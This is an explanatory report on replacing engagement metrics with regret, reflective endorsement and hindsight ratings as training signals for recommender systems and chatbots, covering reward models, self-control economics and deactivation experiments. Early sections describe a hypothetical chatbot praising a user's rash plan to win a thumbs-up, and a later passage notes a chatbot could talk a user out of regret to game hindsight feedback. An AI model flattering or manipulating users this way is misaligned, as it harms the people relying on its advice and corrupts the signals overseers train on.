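# Regret and Reflective Endorsement as Training Signals for AI Systems

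## What engagement measures and what could replace it

Recommender systems pick which videos, posts, songs or products a person sees next, and chatbots write replies to whatever a person types. The companies that run these systems tune them with feedback from users, most of which arrives within seconds, such as a click, a finished video, another message or a thumbs-up. This feedback is plentiful, easy to collect and clearly related to what people want. But people click on things they later wish they had skipped, and heavier use can go along with less benefit.

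Some researchers and companies would rather train on judgments that people make later, once they have had time to think or have seen the results of an interaction. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) explains that most AI systems optimize some set of metrics, so critics who want to stop using clicks have to propose a substitute. Whether regret, approval on reflection or a look back over the past month could replace clicks is largely a question about measurement.

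### An evening of use

Suppose a man opens a video app at ten in the evening, meaning to stay ten minutes, and stays an hour. He watches eighty clips, likes six and sends a funny one to his sister. After one clip the app shows the question "Was this video worth your time?" and he picks "mostly". If a friend had phoned at half past ten to ask how he felt, he would have said relaxed. At seven the next morning he is tired and wishes he had gone to bed. But a month later he is glad to have the app, because he used a clip from that evening to fix a leaking tap and his sister still sends the funny one back to him.

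On another evening he tells a chatbot that he wants to quit his job and put his savings into a friend's coffee van. The chatbot calls the plan brave and well thought out. He gives the reply a thumbs-up, keeps typing for forty minutes and goes to bed elated. He has no regrets the next morning, since nothing has happened yet. A month later he has resigned, the van needs a new engine, and he wishes the chatbot had asked him hard questions about the plan.

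The clicks and ratings look good on both evenings. The next morning, he regrets watching the videos, though he is later glad he did. It is also too early for him to see that the plan is bad. A company that trained on next-day regret would have penalized the app and rewarded the chatbot.

Engagement is any recorded act of use, which here means the clips, the likes, the share and the forty minutes of typing. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey et al., 2024), which came out of a workshop with people from seven large platforms, distinguishes engagement from retention, which is whether people return to a product over weeks or months. Retention involves an active choice to open the app, so it is a little closer to a decision than watching a clip that started by itself. But a habit the man dislikes would also bring him back. *Functional Misalignment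 in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) argues that behavioral data lean towards fast, emotional reactions because these are frequent, similar from person to person and therefore easy to predict.

The thumbs-up and the "mostly" are immediate ratings, judgments a person gives during or just after an interaction, before its consequences are known. The "mostly" is also an answer to an item-level survey, a question about one post, video or reply. Platforms usually show these surveys to a small random sample of users, whereas a like button is always there and only some people choose to press it. A user-level survey is about the whole product or the person's life.

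The man would have told his friend on the phone about his experienced well-being, which is how a person feels moment by moment, reported at the time or reconstructed soon after. Retrospective well-being is how people judge a past period, or their life, when they look back. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), guidelines for national statistics offices, makes much the same distinction between "affect", a person's feelings at a particular point in time, and "life evaluation", a reflective assessment of a life or some part of it.

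Regret is the judgment and feeling that one would have done better to choose otherwise. Zeelenberg and Pieters (2007), in *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0*, give it two preconditions: the person had a hand in what happened, and a different decision would have turned out better. They borrow an example from the psychologist Janet Landman, in which the Tooth Fairy forgets a child's lost tooth. The child is disappointed, and the parents feel regret. A survey question about regret may therefore miss a user who blames an app for a lost hour, because he is annoyed with the app. Zeelenberg and Pieters also separate regret about an outcome from regret about how one decided. Someone who consulted only a chatbot before buying a van for a business could regret doing so even if the van made money. In machine learning, "regret" is a shortfall in score against a reference strategy, whether or not anyone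 feels regret, as in the benchmark that *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) describes.

Reflective endorsement is a person's approval, on later reflection, of how an interaction went and what it led to. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its chatbot should behave, applies this standard when it accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Hindsight feedback is a narrower signal, a rating collected after the rater has seen the outcome. The outcome can be real or, as *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes, simulated. With a simulated outcome, a rater would read a plausible account of the van's first month before scoring the chatbot's advice.

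An ideal preference is what someone says they would ideally want to choose, rather than what they feel drawn to choose. At ten o'clock, the man's ideal preference was to watch ten minutes of videos and then go to bed.

All of these stand in for a person's considered interests, meaning what they would want for themselves when informed, unhurried and not under pressure. Nobody can record those interests directly, and they may not always exist. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that people hold several layers of preference at once, from passing urges to lasting values, that all of them change over time, and that asking about a preference partly creates it. Perhaps the man had no settled view of his hour of videos until somebody asked. Considered interests are therefore sometimes unclear, but it is hard to believe that the man's were unclear about the coffee van.

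### How a judgment becomes a training target

A company cannot ask people to judge every reply a chatbot might write. So its engineers collect some judgments, train a second model (the reward model) to predict them, and use the predictions to adjust the chatbot. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe the whole procedure for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and they say openly that the aim is engagement.

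Trained annotators read a conversation with two possible next replies and choose the more engaging one. The reward model gives each reply a score, and a formula turns the gap between the scores into a probability:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A one-point lead raises it to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices more probable, with the largest corrections where the model had given those choices a low probability.

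Nie and colleagues also train smaller models on the behavior of real users. One predicts whether a user will continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply, and another predicts whether the user will give the reply a thumbs-up. The man with the coffee van did both, so training on his conversation would teach each model to treat praise as a good response to a rash plan.

Engineers then adjust the chatbot, commonly in one of two ways. In rejection sampling, the chatbot writes several replies to the same message, the reward model scores them, and the best one joins a set of examples for the chatbot to imitate if its score clears a threshold. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes replies, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself, because the reward model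 is reliable only for replies resembling those that people judged, and a chatbot trained hard enough to raise its score will find odd replies that score well for bad reasons. Nie and colleagues set a ceiling of 65% on how often the reward model should score a new chatbot's replies above the old one's, and they treat anything higher as a warning.

This arithmetic works whatever question the annotators were asked. If the question were "which reply would you be glad of in a month?" instead of "which reply is more engaging?", the same steps would train a chatbot to give the replies predicted to do best on the new question, though the hard part is getting answers that are worth predicting.

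Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", shown in a random share of viewing sessions. Engineers group the five possible answers into two categories and train a small model to predict which one a viewer's answer would fall into, using the predictions that the main system already makes about each viewer and video. They then add the small model's output to the ranking formula as another input.

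According to Cunningham and colleagues, the core of such a formula is typically a weighted sum of predictions. Suppose the app gives weight 1 to the chance that the man finishes a clip and weight 5 to the chance that he likes it. A prank video with chances of 60% and 4% scores 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80. A plumbing video with chances of 45% and 3% scores 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60, so the prank video ranks first. If the app also gives weight 1 to the chance that he would call the clip worth his time, at 30% for the prank video and 70% for the plumbing video, the totals become 1.10 and 1.30, and the plumbing video ranks first.

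### Four levels of use

Cunningham and colleagues point out that "platforms maximize X" can mean four things. X may be a company goal, such as the number of people who open the app each day. It may be the measure used in a long-run comparison, where the company withholds new features from a random group of users (the holdout group) for six to twelve months and then compares that group with other users. It may be the measure used in a launch test, an experiment of a week or two to decide whether to release one change. Or it may be a weight in the ranking formula, like the 1 and the 5 above.

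A measure that works well at one level can be useless at another. The man's view of the app after a month would make a reasonable company goal, and with enough users it could work in a holdout comparison, but it can't decide a test that ends after a week. Nie and colleagues tested each new chatbot for seven days, measuring how regularly people used it and how much it was used by those who tried it. The man was happy for his first seven days, so a test of that length would miss his later view. That view also can't go directly into a ranking formula, which needs a number for every clip before he sees it. The formula can only use a prediction of his view, and somebody has to build and check the model that makes the prediction.

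Companies also mix measures across levels. Meta added its survey about interests to the ranking formula but judges the result primarily by retention. Users' answers about one video therefore help determine which video they see next, but whether Meta keeps the survey ultimately depends on how often users return.

### Five tests for a signal

Validity, meaning whether the signal tracks considered interests, comes first. Measurement theory, the part of social science that deals with turning ideas into numbers, divides validity into smaller checks. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists several, including whether a measure covers every relevant aspect of a concept, agrees with other measures of it, and predicts what it should. The result of that last check depends on what one decides the measure should predict. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues ask users how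 likely they are to return to the platform for more posts like the one they just saw, then compare the answers with other surveys and next-day visits. This is a sensible way to validate a forecast of return visits, but it doesn't show whether those visits are good for anyone.

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) instead treats value as a hidden quantity and infers it from clicks, likes and shares together. The method needs one trusted signal, for which the developers already know the probability that a user who gives it got something of value. They don't need to know this for every signal, but someone still has to establish it for the trusted one.

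Reliability is whether the same person would answer the same way again. Psychologists check it by asking the same people the same question twice, which they call test-retest reliability. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) notes that people who label data for AI rarely do this. The check is awkward for later judgments because people may learn something between the two answers. If the man changes his mind about the chatbot because the engine failed, his answers should differ. The second question has to come after he has forgotten his first answer but before anything happens that could change it. Some unreliability is tolerable in training because random errors tend to cancel out over many thousands of answers, but the system will learn an error that leans the same way every time.

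User judgments differ in how precisely they can be traced to one reply or one design change. A thumbs-up applies to a particular reply, while a user's satisfaction with a month of watching clips reflects a couple of thousand of them, as well as the user's job and sleep, and the weather. A deactivation trial, which pays randomly chosen users to stop using a product for a set time, is even less specific because it compares using the whole product with not using it.

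Large experiments can make up for some of this. Researchers express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much scores vary between people. By a common rule of thumb, each group in a two-group experiment needs about 16 divided by the square of the effect to detect it reliably. An effect of 0.05 SD takes about 6,400 people per group, and an effect of 0.01 SD takes about 160,000. A big platform can find that many people for one test, but hardly for every change it makes in a year, and most academic researchers can't find them at all.

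Nearly every user leaves clicks behind, but very few fill in surveys. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) therefore describes behavioral signals as dense and questionnaire answers as sparse. Sparse answers from a random sample can still be better than dense data from users who happen to click a lot, but people who skip surveys may differ from those who reply. Bakhshi and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to respondents from groups that seldom respond, based on traits such as age, region and past use. These weights can only adjust for traits that the company has on record. They can't account for people who deleted the app in disgust last week and will never see the survey, and a survey sent a month later will miss more of these people.

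The last test is how well a signal resists manipulation, since a system trained to raise it may be able to do so without doing the person any good. Immediate ratings of advice are weak here because, as Liang and colleagues explain, a person who rates advice on the spot is rating a forecast of how things will go, and the advice has just shaped that forecast. Hindsight feedback reduces this influence, because the van's engine is broken whatever the chatbot said about it. But if the man has been talking to the same chatbot all month, it has had time to persuade him that the van was a valuable lesson. Zeelenberg and Pieters hold that people regret a decision less the more justifiable it seems, and a chatbot can keep supplying justifications. Other people can manipulate a signal too. Cunningham and colleagues warn that users can game engagement and controls such as the report button, for instance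 by reporting posts to bury them. A survey that appears at random is harder to game this way because nobody can volunteer to answer it.

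## Self-control models: when more use means less benefit

Textbook economics assumes that people choose what is best for them. On that assumption, the man who opened a video app for ten minutes and stayed an hour was better off for staying, and a company that keeps him watching longer benefits him. Economists call this inference from what people do to what they want "revealed preference", and for decades some of them have built models in which it fails. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, sort those models into three families. The families differ in how they explain what goes wrong after the first ten minutes, and therefore in whether he would regret staying and what he would pay to prevent it.

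### Three explanations of the extra fifty minutes

A person with present bias gives extra weight to whatever is happening now. In the version that David Laibson published in 1997 and Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin developed in 1999, the person values a plan at

U = u(now) + β × [δ × u(next period) + δ² × u(the period after) + …]

Here u is the benefit in each period, and δ measures ordinary patience and is usually just below 1. The new parameter, β, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks all future benefits by the same factor.

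Suppose β is 0.7 and δ is 1, and the extra fifty minutes bring the man 6 units of pleasure tonight and 8 units of tiredness tomorrow. At breakfast both are still in the future, so the extra viewing is worth 0.7 × (6 − 8) = −1.4, and he decides to go to bed early. At ten past ten the pleasure is immediate and only the tiredness is discounted, so the extra viewing is worth 6 − 0.7 × 8 = 0.4, and he keeps watching.

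Economists who use this model usually take the person's true interest to be the sum without β, here 6 − 8 = −2, which agrees with his ideal preference at breakfast. The formula has no term for regret, but a person who later weighs the pleasure against the tiredness fairly will wish he had stopped. People may not weigh them fairly the next morning, when they are still tired but the pleasure is over. If the videos had been worth 10 units to him, the hour would have been a good choice, but he might still have woken up regretting it.

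His demand for a time limit depends on whether he foresees the problem. A sophisticated user knows at breakfast that he will weaken at night, and would give up as much as 1.4 units for a lock on the app. A naive user expects to stop unaided and sees no use for a lock. Laibson (2018) said in a lecture that naive agents prefer freedom and would never bind themselves without some compensating benefit. He also cited studies of gym users as evidence that people are at least partly naive. John notes in *When Commitment Fails* that commitment reduces flexibility, so even a sophisticated user may refuse the lock because he might need the app tonight to fix the leaking tap.

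Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a different account in 2001, in which temptation is costly even to people who resist it. They give each option a value and a temptation, and they score the whole menu of options:

worth of a menu = highest (value + temptation) − highest temptation

The person picks the option with the highest sum of value and temptation. For example, bed might have a value of 5 and no temptation, while the videos have a value of 2 and a temptation of 2. If the phone is in the kitchen, bed is the only option and the menu is worth 5. If the phone is on the nightstand, the person still chooses bed, by 5 to 4, but the menu is worth only 5 − 2 = 3 because resisting the videos takes effort worth 2 units. If the temptation of the videos rises to 4, the person chooses them by 6 to 5, and the menu is worth 6 − 4 = 2.

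In this account, the person's true interest is how he ranks the menus before he faces them. He would give up 2 units to keep the phone in the kitchen, even though he goes to bed on time either way. The app has made his evening worse, but he has watched nothing and has nothing to regret, so neither engagement data nor a regret survey would detect the harm.

The third family of models divides a person into a farsighted planner and a series of short-sighted doers, one for each moment, as Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin described in 1981. In the simplest form, tonight's doer maximizes tonight's utility, Z(tonight), while the planner maximizes Z(tonight) + Z(tomorrow) + …. The model treats the planner's sum as the person's true interest, which critics dispute. Regret is then the planner's disapproval of what a doer did, and the planner will want a rule, such as no phone after ten, whenever the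 rule would reduce the sum less than the doers' excesses would.

### A model of one session

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) applies the idea of two selves to a feed. The model assumes a company that wants to make its users better off but can only see how long they stay, so any harm comes from misreading behavior, not from greed.

With probability p, the item just watched appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next one without making a decision. Otherwise the reflective self decides, and it leaves if it has had enough. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. While it wants more, an item is worth v on average, and after that further items are worth nothing. Watching an item also means giving up W, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing. Kleinberg and colleagues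 call p the "moreishness" of the content, as with potato chips, and q its "span".

A session then has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is glad to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each one brings a net v − W. In the second, it has had enough, but the impulsive self carries on for an average of p/(1 − p) further items, each of which costs W. Adding the phases gives

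expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If the second sum is negative, the reflective self foresees this and doesn't open the app. With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the reflective self wants ten items and gains 5 units from them. The table shows what happens as the company makes the content harder to stop consuming.

| Moreishness (p) | Items wanted | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
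|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 (about 0.83) | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 if he opened the app, so he stays away | −4 if he opened it |

Engineers who watch session length will see each increase in p from 0 to 5/6 as an improvement, but if p rises any further, the user quits outright. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can vary only p, the setting with the longest sessions always gives the user exactly zero benefit. They suggest this could explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

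Now suppose the company leaves p at 0 and finds clips that hold the reflective self's interest longer, with q = 13/14. Sessions again average 14 items, but the benefit is 7 instead of 1.

The sudden exit depends on the strong assumption that the reflective self correctly forecasts its own sessions. A naive user would keep opening the app at p = 0.9, so his retention would look excellent even though he would lose 4 units each time.

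### When engagement is still a good guide

A company controls p, q and v only indirectly, by choosing features such as topic, length and editing style. Each choice produces some combination of the three numbers. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of possible combinations the "content manifold" (a manifold is, roughly, a curve or a surface). Its shape determines whether longer sessions mean users benefit more.

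In one of their examples, content that appeals more to the impulsive self is also more enjoyable for the reflective self. If q stays at 0.9 and W at 1, and v = 1.5 + 0.9p, the benefit rises from 5 at p = 0 to a peak of 9 at p = 2/3, where sessions average 12 items. Up to that point, longer sessions go with greater benefit. Beyond it, sessions keep growing to about 23 items while the benefit falls to zero.

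This example also shows a risk of using regret as a training target. At the best point, the user still watches two items per session that he didn't want. A company that trained its feed to eliminate unwanted viewing would go back to p = 0 and cut his benefit from 9 to 5. Unwanted viewing also drops to zero if he deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore recommend asking people how much unwanted time they spend to estimate p, but not simply minimizing the answer.

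They prove that if the feed with the longest sessions isn't the best feed for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best feed or have a longer span and less value per item. The second case can occur without any lapse of self-control, as when a repair that one short video could explain is spread over a series of eight. Maximizing engagement works well if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. For example, if p never exceeds 0.05, every feed's v stays within 0.02 of 1.5, and the best feed produces ten-item sessions, their theorem limits the loss from maximizing engagement to about 0.5 units, out of a benefit of about 5.

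To find out which situation it is in, a company could survey users after sessions and compare the answers across whole versions of the feed. The paper's theorem on the subject implies that comparing longer and shorter sessions within one version can mislead. In the feed with p = 0.8 above, nine-item sessions bring an average benefit of about −0.3 and thirty-item sessions about 4.4, because very long sessions mostly happen on evenings when the user really wanted to watch. Longer sessions would therefore get better answers, even though users were better off before the company raised p.

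Usage data can provide some evidence of moreishness without a survey. People differ in what else they could be doing, so as p rises, those with better alternatives stop coming, while those who remain stay longer. Longer sessions with fewer visitors are therefore a bad sign. A pause in the feed gives the reflective self a chance to leave, so if many people leave then, the content before it was probably moreish. Autoplay removes such pauses, so if switching it on lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

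### Separating enrichment from temptation

Kleinberg and colleagues diagnose a feed as a whole. Anwar and colleagues try to estimate, for each user and item, how much good the item does (its "enrichment") and how strongly it attracts (its "temptation"). They assume that people weigh both when they choose and when they rate, but with different weights:

choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

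rating score = f × enrichment + (1 − f) × temptation, with f greater than c

The condition that f exceeds c means that people reflect more when they rate something than when they pick it. Take c = 0.25 and f = 0.75. A plumbing video with an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2 gets a choice score of 3.5 and a rating score of 6.5. A prank video with an enrichment of 3 and a temptation of 9 gets 7.5 and 4.5. So the man picks the prank video but rates the plumbing video higher. Someone who knew the two weights could recover the 8 and the 2 from the 3.5 and the 6.5, since there are two equations and two unknowns. In practice nobody knows the weights, so a computer searches for the weights, enrichments and temptations that together best fit a large body of choices and ratings.

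The recommender also has to allow for what else the user might do. One of the three authors once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs to nearly four hours, from a DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. (He or she finally saw it on a fifteen-hour flight.) Anwar and colleagues therefore score a recommendation by the enrichment it can be expected to lead to:

chance of being chosen × its enrichment + chance of being refused × average enrichment of the alternative

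If the alternative is worth 2, a documentary worth 8 that the user picks 10% of the time scores 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6. A popular science show worth 6 that the user picks 60% of the time scores 3.6 + 0.8 = 4.4, so it is the better recommendation. The paper proves that recommending the highest-scoring item each round is optimal if the platform knows everything except which alternative is available at that moment. Without that knowledge, the platform has to assume that the attractiveness of the alternatives follows a bell curve and ask users how enriching they find them.

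Anwar and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated users choosing among 250 items and 100 outside activities, and it beat recommenders that used only clicks, only ratings, only enrichment or only temptation. When the platform's items were on average more enriching and less tempting than the outside activities, ranking by clicks also beat ranking by ratings, because the ratings-based system kept suggesting enriching items that people passed over for something worse. Replacing engagement with a more reflective signal can backfire if people ignore the recommendations. When the outside activities were more enriching, the method did best by steering people off the platform, for instance by showing a procrastinating student something dull, which few companies seem likely to do.

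The simulated users behaved as the model assumes, so their results show that the arithmetic works but reveal little about people. A second test used MovieLens, which contains 32 million film ratings by about 201,000 people. It doesn't record which recommended films people saw and passed over, so Anwar and colleagues simulated those choices from the dates of the ratings. They also assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. The method again performed best, but no real viewer received a recommendation from it. The assumption that ratings reflect more thought than choices is plausible for a film rated the next day, but doubtful for a thumbs-up that the man gives a chatbot seconds after it has called him brave.

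### Measuring temptation with payments and limits

The best evidence on the size of these effects comes from an experiment in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). Its model adds temptation and habit to ordinary demand. Temptation makes people use more in the moment than they would have chosen in advance, and with habit, today's use raises tomorrow's demand. People may foresee all, some or none of their temptation.

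In March and April 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't reveal the study's purpose. Participants installed an app that recorded their phone use, and the study ran until late July. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for a combined average of 153 minutes a day.

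A random quarter of participants could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues attribute this persistence to habit.

Separately, a random 60% of participants received a tool for setting daily limits on each app, with changes taking effect the next day. Although nobody paid them to use it, 89% set a limit that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had one more than three weeks after the last survey. Use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. This is hard to explain by revealed preference,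 because people who always do what is best for themselves have no reason to pay for fewer options.

The researchers also asked participants to predict their use over the coming weeks, reminded them of their recent average, and offered a small reward for accuracy. The control group still underestimated its use over the next three weeks in every survey, by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%.

Allcott and colleagues use these results to estimate the strength of temptation in dollars. The bonus of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes, so reducing it by a full hour would take about $2.68. In the first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24 minutes, as much as a charge of about $1.09 an hour would have, and the researchers treat that amount as the strength of temptation. Converted the same way, the forecasting error is 27 cents, which suggests that people overlook about a quarter of their temptation.

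They then add the long-run effect of habit. In their model, using less now reduces demand later, so the 24 minutes eventually grow to 48, or 31% of all use. People usually quote the 31%, but half of it comes from the model of habit. The same model implies that the effect of the limits should have grown during the experiment, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. Allcott and colleagues point out this tension. Most of their alternative calculations give more than 31%, but the 16% is safer because they measured it.

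The amount of use caused by self-control problems varies so much between people that a feed that treated everyone as the average user would be wrong about most of them. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), an update for policymakers, attributes less than 10 minutes of daily use to self-control problems for 22% of participants (26% in the earlier paper) and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

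Overuse can also take up a large share of people's time without causing a large loss. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss at about 22 cents per person per day, or $4.62 over three weeks, close to what participants would pay for the limits. It is small because the extra minutes are nearly worth having. People can use a product more than they would like and still be much better off with it than without it.

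### What else could explain the results

These estimates compare what people choose in advance with what they do when the time comes, so none of them depends on anyone reporting regret. They still depend partly on stated wishes, because the surveys asked participants what limits they would like and then encouraged them to set those limits. Allcott and colleagues expect the tool would have had a smaller effect without this guidance.

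Habit alone could produce the lasting effect of the bonus, and habit isn't necessarily a mistake. A person may use an app more because he has learned how to find good things on it or has made friends there. So the evidence for self-control problems has to come mainly from the limits.

The low predictions don't necessarily reflect weak self-control, since people also misjudge things that don't tempt them. General carelessness doesn't explain them well, because participants predicted the effect of the bonus almost perfectly (52 minutes against an actual 56), and a larger reward for accuracy didn't reduce the bias. But the gap is only 4%, which by itself can't distinguish weak will from mild optimism. Willingness to pay for a lock is better evidence of a self-control problem, because someone who was merely bad at forecasting would have no reason to buy one.

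Some people may have set limits to please the researchers, or without thinking much about it. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) gives good grounds for this worry. In its experiment on gym attendance, with 1,248 people, many signed up for contracts that penalized them for not exercising, and they did exercise more. But mistaken beliefs and noise in how people valued the contracts explained part of the demand. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept their limits for weeks instead of signing up once, and that those who used the limits most also scored higher on other measures of self-control problems. They add that the value people put on the bonus implies even more perceived temptation than the limits do. These replies address noise fairly well, but they are less convincing about the wish to please, since someone who wants to look responsible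 could do all of these things.

The limits may also have moved some use elsewhere, since about half of the time they removed went to other apps on the same phone. The limits people set would have cut their earlier phone use by 53 minutes a day, well over twice the actual reduction, but people often overrode them. An override could be a lapse or a sensible change of plan.

Bao (2026), in *Just One More Clip*, looks for self-control problems in people's purchases, which aren't influenced by a wish to please a researcher. In his model, temptation lasts only a few minutes, which makes short videos especially hard to resist. If each minute has a true value of −1 and the first two minutes each add a temptation of 3, a one-minute clip feels worth 2 and a ten-minute video feels worth −4. The user skips the long video but watches clip after clip, because the temptation starts again with each one.

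Bao's data cover 11,512 American viewers of a drama with eighty one-minute episodes, which people buy tokens to watch. A $4.99 package covers about eight episodes at 62 cents each, while a $29.99 package covers the whole series at about 37 cents each. Someone who keeps buying the small package may be failing to admit that he will go on watching, or he may be reasonably cautious about a show he doesn't know yet. To allow for such caution, Bao calculates how much buyers of the small package at each stage would have saved or lost if they had all bought the $9.99 one instead. On average, they would have lost money by switching before episode 40 or after episode 70. In between, they would have saved 20 cents, 30 cents and $2.62 in successive blocks of ten episodes. Bao calls this strong evidence of self-control problems, but it seems only suggestive, since each of those three blocks has fewer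 than a hundred observations.

### Limits as a signal

Platforms could collect such evidence themselves. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching whether more people add breaks to their feeds as the company optimizes for engagement. If so, the longer sessions are probably making users worse off. Allcott and colleagues, in their 2026 update, similarly distinguish addictive features from engaging ones. People use addictive features in the moment but, when choosing in advance, would rather do without them.

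How informative a limit is depends on its design. *SwitchTube* (2026), which presents a prototype of an adjustable commitment tool, reports that stricter tools generally reduce screen time more, and that users can easily ignore the limits in Apple's Screen Time. But a limit that nobody can lift may lock people into choices they come to regret. In their experiment, Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned participants to limits they could extend at once, after a delay of two, five or twenty minutes, or not at all. The reasoning behind a delay is that temptation may fade quickly, so a person who still wants the app after five minutes probably has a real use for it. If that is right, an extension after a delay is better evidence of considered interests than an instant one.

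The time limit a person picks is harder to interpret. *Are screen time limits backfiring?*, a Techno Sapiens newsletter article, describes an experiment in which people with low limits of 10 to 40 seconds spent less time than people with no limit, and it warns that generous limits may increase use. People seem to set their limit at the most use they would tolerate and then treat it as an allowance. An engineer who took a sixty-minute limit to mean that the user wanted sixty minutes would train the feed on the wrong target.

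Few people set limits on their use unless prompted. At the start of the *Digital Addiction* experiment, only 5% of participants reported using an app to restrict their phone use. Neither people who are happy with their use nor naive users, who expect to stop on their own, see a reason to set a limit, so a company cannot tell the two groups apart from its records.

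## Trials that take the product away

A company's usage records can't show whether an app is good for the people who use it. Comparing heavy users with light ones can't either, since scrolling may cause loneliness or result from it. A deactivation trial avoids this problem by choosing at random who leaves the app. Researchers then ask those who left and a comparison group the same questions.

### Four weeks off Facebook

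In *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?*, Allcott and Gentzkow (2025) look back on a trial they ran with Luca Braghieri and Sarah Eichmeyer before the 2018 American midterm elections. They recruited 1,661 Facebook users and paid a random group to quit for four weeks. Those who quit knew less about the news and became less politically polarized. They were also happier, less anxious and less depressed.

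*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) estimates that taking a break from Facebook improved well-being by about 0.09 SD. The break freed about an hour a day, and people spent more time watching television alone and more time with family and friends. Several weeks after it ended, they were using the Facebook app just over a fifth less than the control group.

The economists also asked people how much they would need to be paid to stay off Facebook for four weeks. Before the break, the median answer was about $100. Deactivation lowered the amount people wanted for another four weeks off by up to 14%.

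This trial supports several verdicts on Facebook. Using it made people a little unhappier and better informed, and they valued it at about $25 a week. The drop in their later use comes closest to reflective endorsement of a life with less Facebook, since they had recently lived both with and without it. But they went back to most of their old use, and a broken habit could explain the remaining drop.

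### Two larger trials before the 2020 election

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, repeated the experiment with about twenty times as many people. The *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* published the work in 2026. Eight of the authors worked at Meta, which owns both platforms. However, the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

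Meta placed invitations at the top of users' feeds. The main analysis covers 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27% of each sample $150 to stay off for the six weeks before the election. They offered everyone else $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the trials measure the effect of five extra weeks off. Because the control group took a break too, everyone felt part of a deactivation study.

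In surveys before and after, people reported how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious, on a five-point scale from "never" to "all of the time". Allcott and colleagues combined the three answers into an index of emotional state.

Participants could log back in whenever they liked, but they then lost their payment. On a typical day in the last five weeks, 15% to 20% of the people offered $150 used the platform, against about 90% of the control group. To estimate the effect of staying off completely, the researchers essentially divide the gap between the groups by the share of use that the offer removed. For Facebook that share was 0.87, so a gap of about 0.052 SD gives an estimated effect of 0.060 SD.

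For Instagram the effect was 0.041 SD, also an improvement but a less secure result. The wider project tested 61 outcomes, most of them political, and testing that many will produce some apparent effects by chance. After a correction for this, the Facebook result still met the threshold the researchers had set in advance, but the Instagram result did not. On both platforms, happiness changed most and anxiety least.

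These effects are small. Leaving Facebook would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Averaged over the two platforms and three questions, the change amounts to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioral therapy improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average, so quitting Facebook had about 22% of that effect and quitting Instagram about 15%.

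People who quit one app spent most of the freed time on other apps, so the trials don't compare life with an app to life without a phone. About a quarter of each sample let the researchers record their phone use. In that group, leaving Facebook cut Facebook use by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9 minutes. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes a day, and people spent essentially all of it on other apps. The Instagram trial therefore compares Instagram with a mixture of alternatives such as TikTok, YouTube and web browsing, and a harm common to all of these wouldn't show up.

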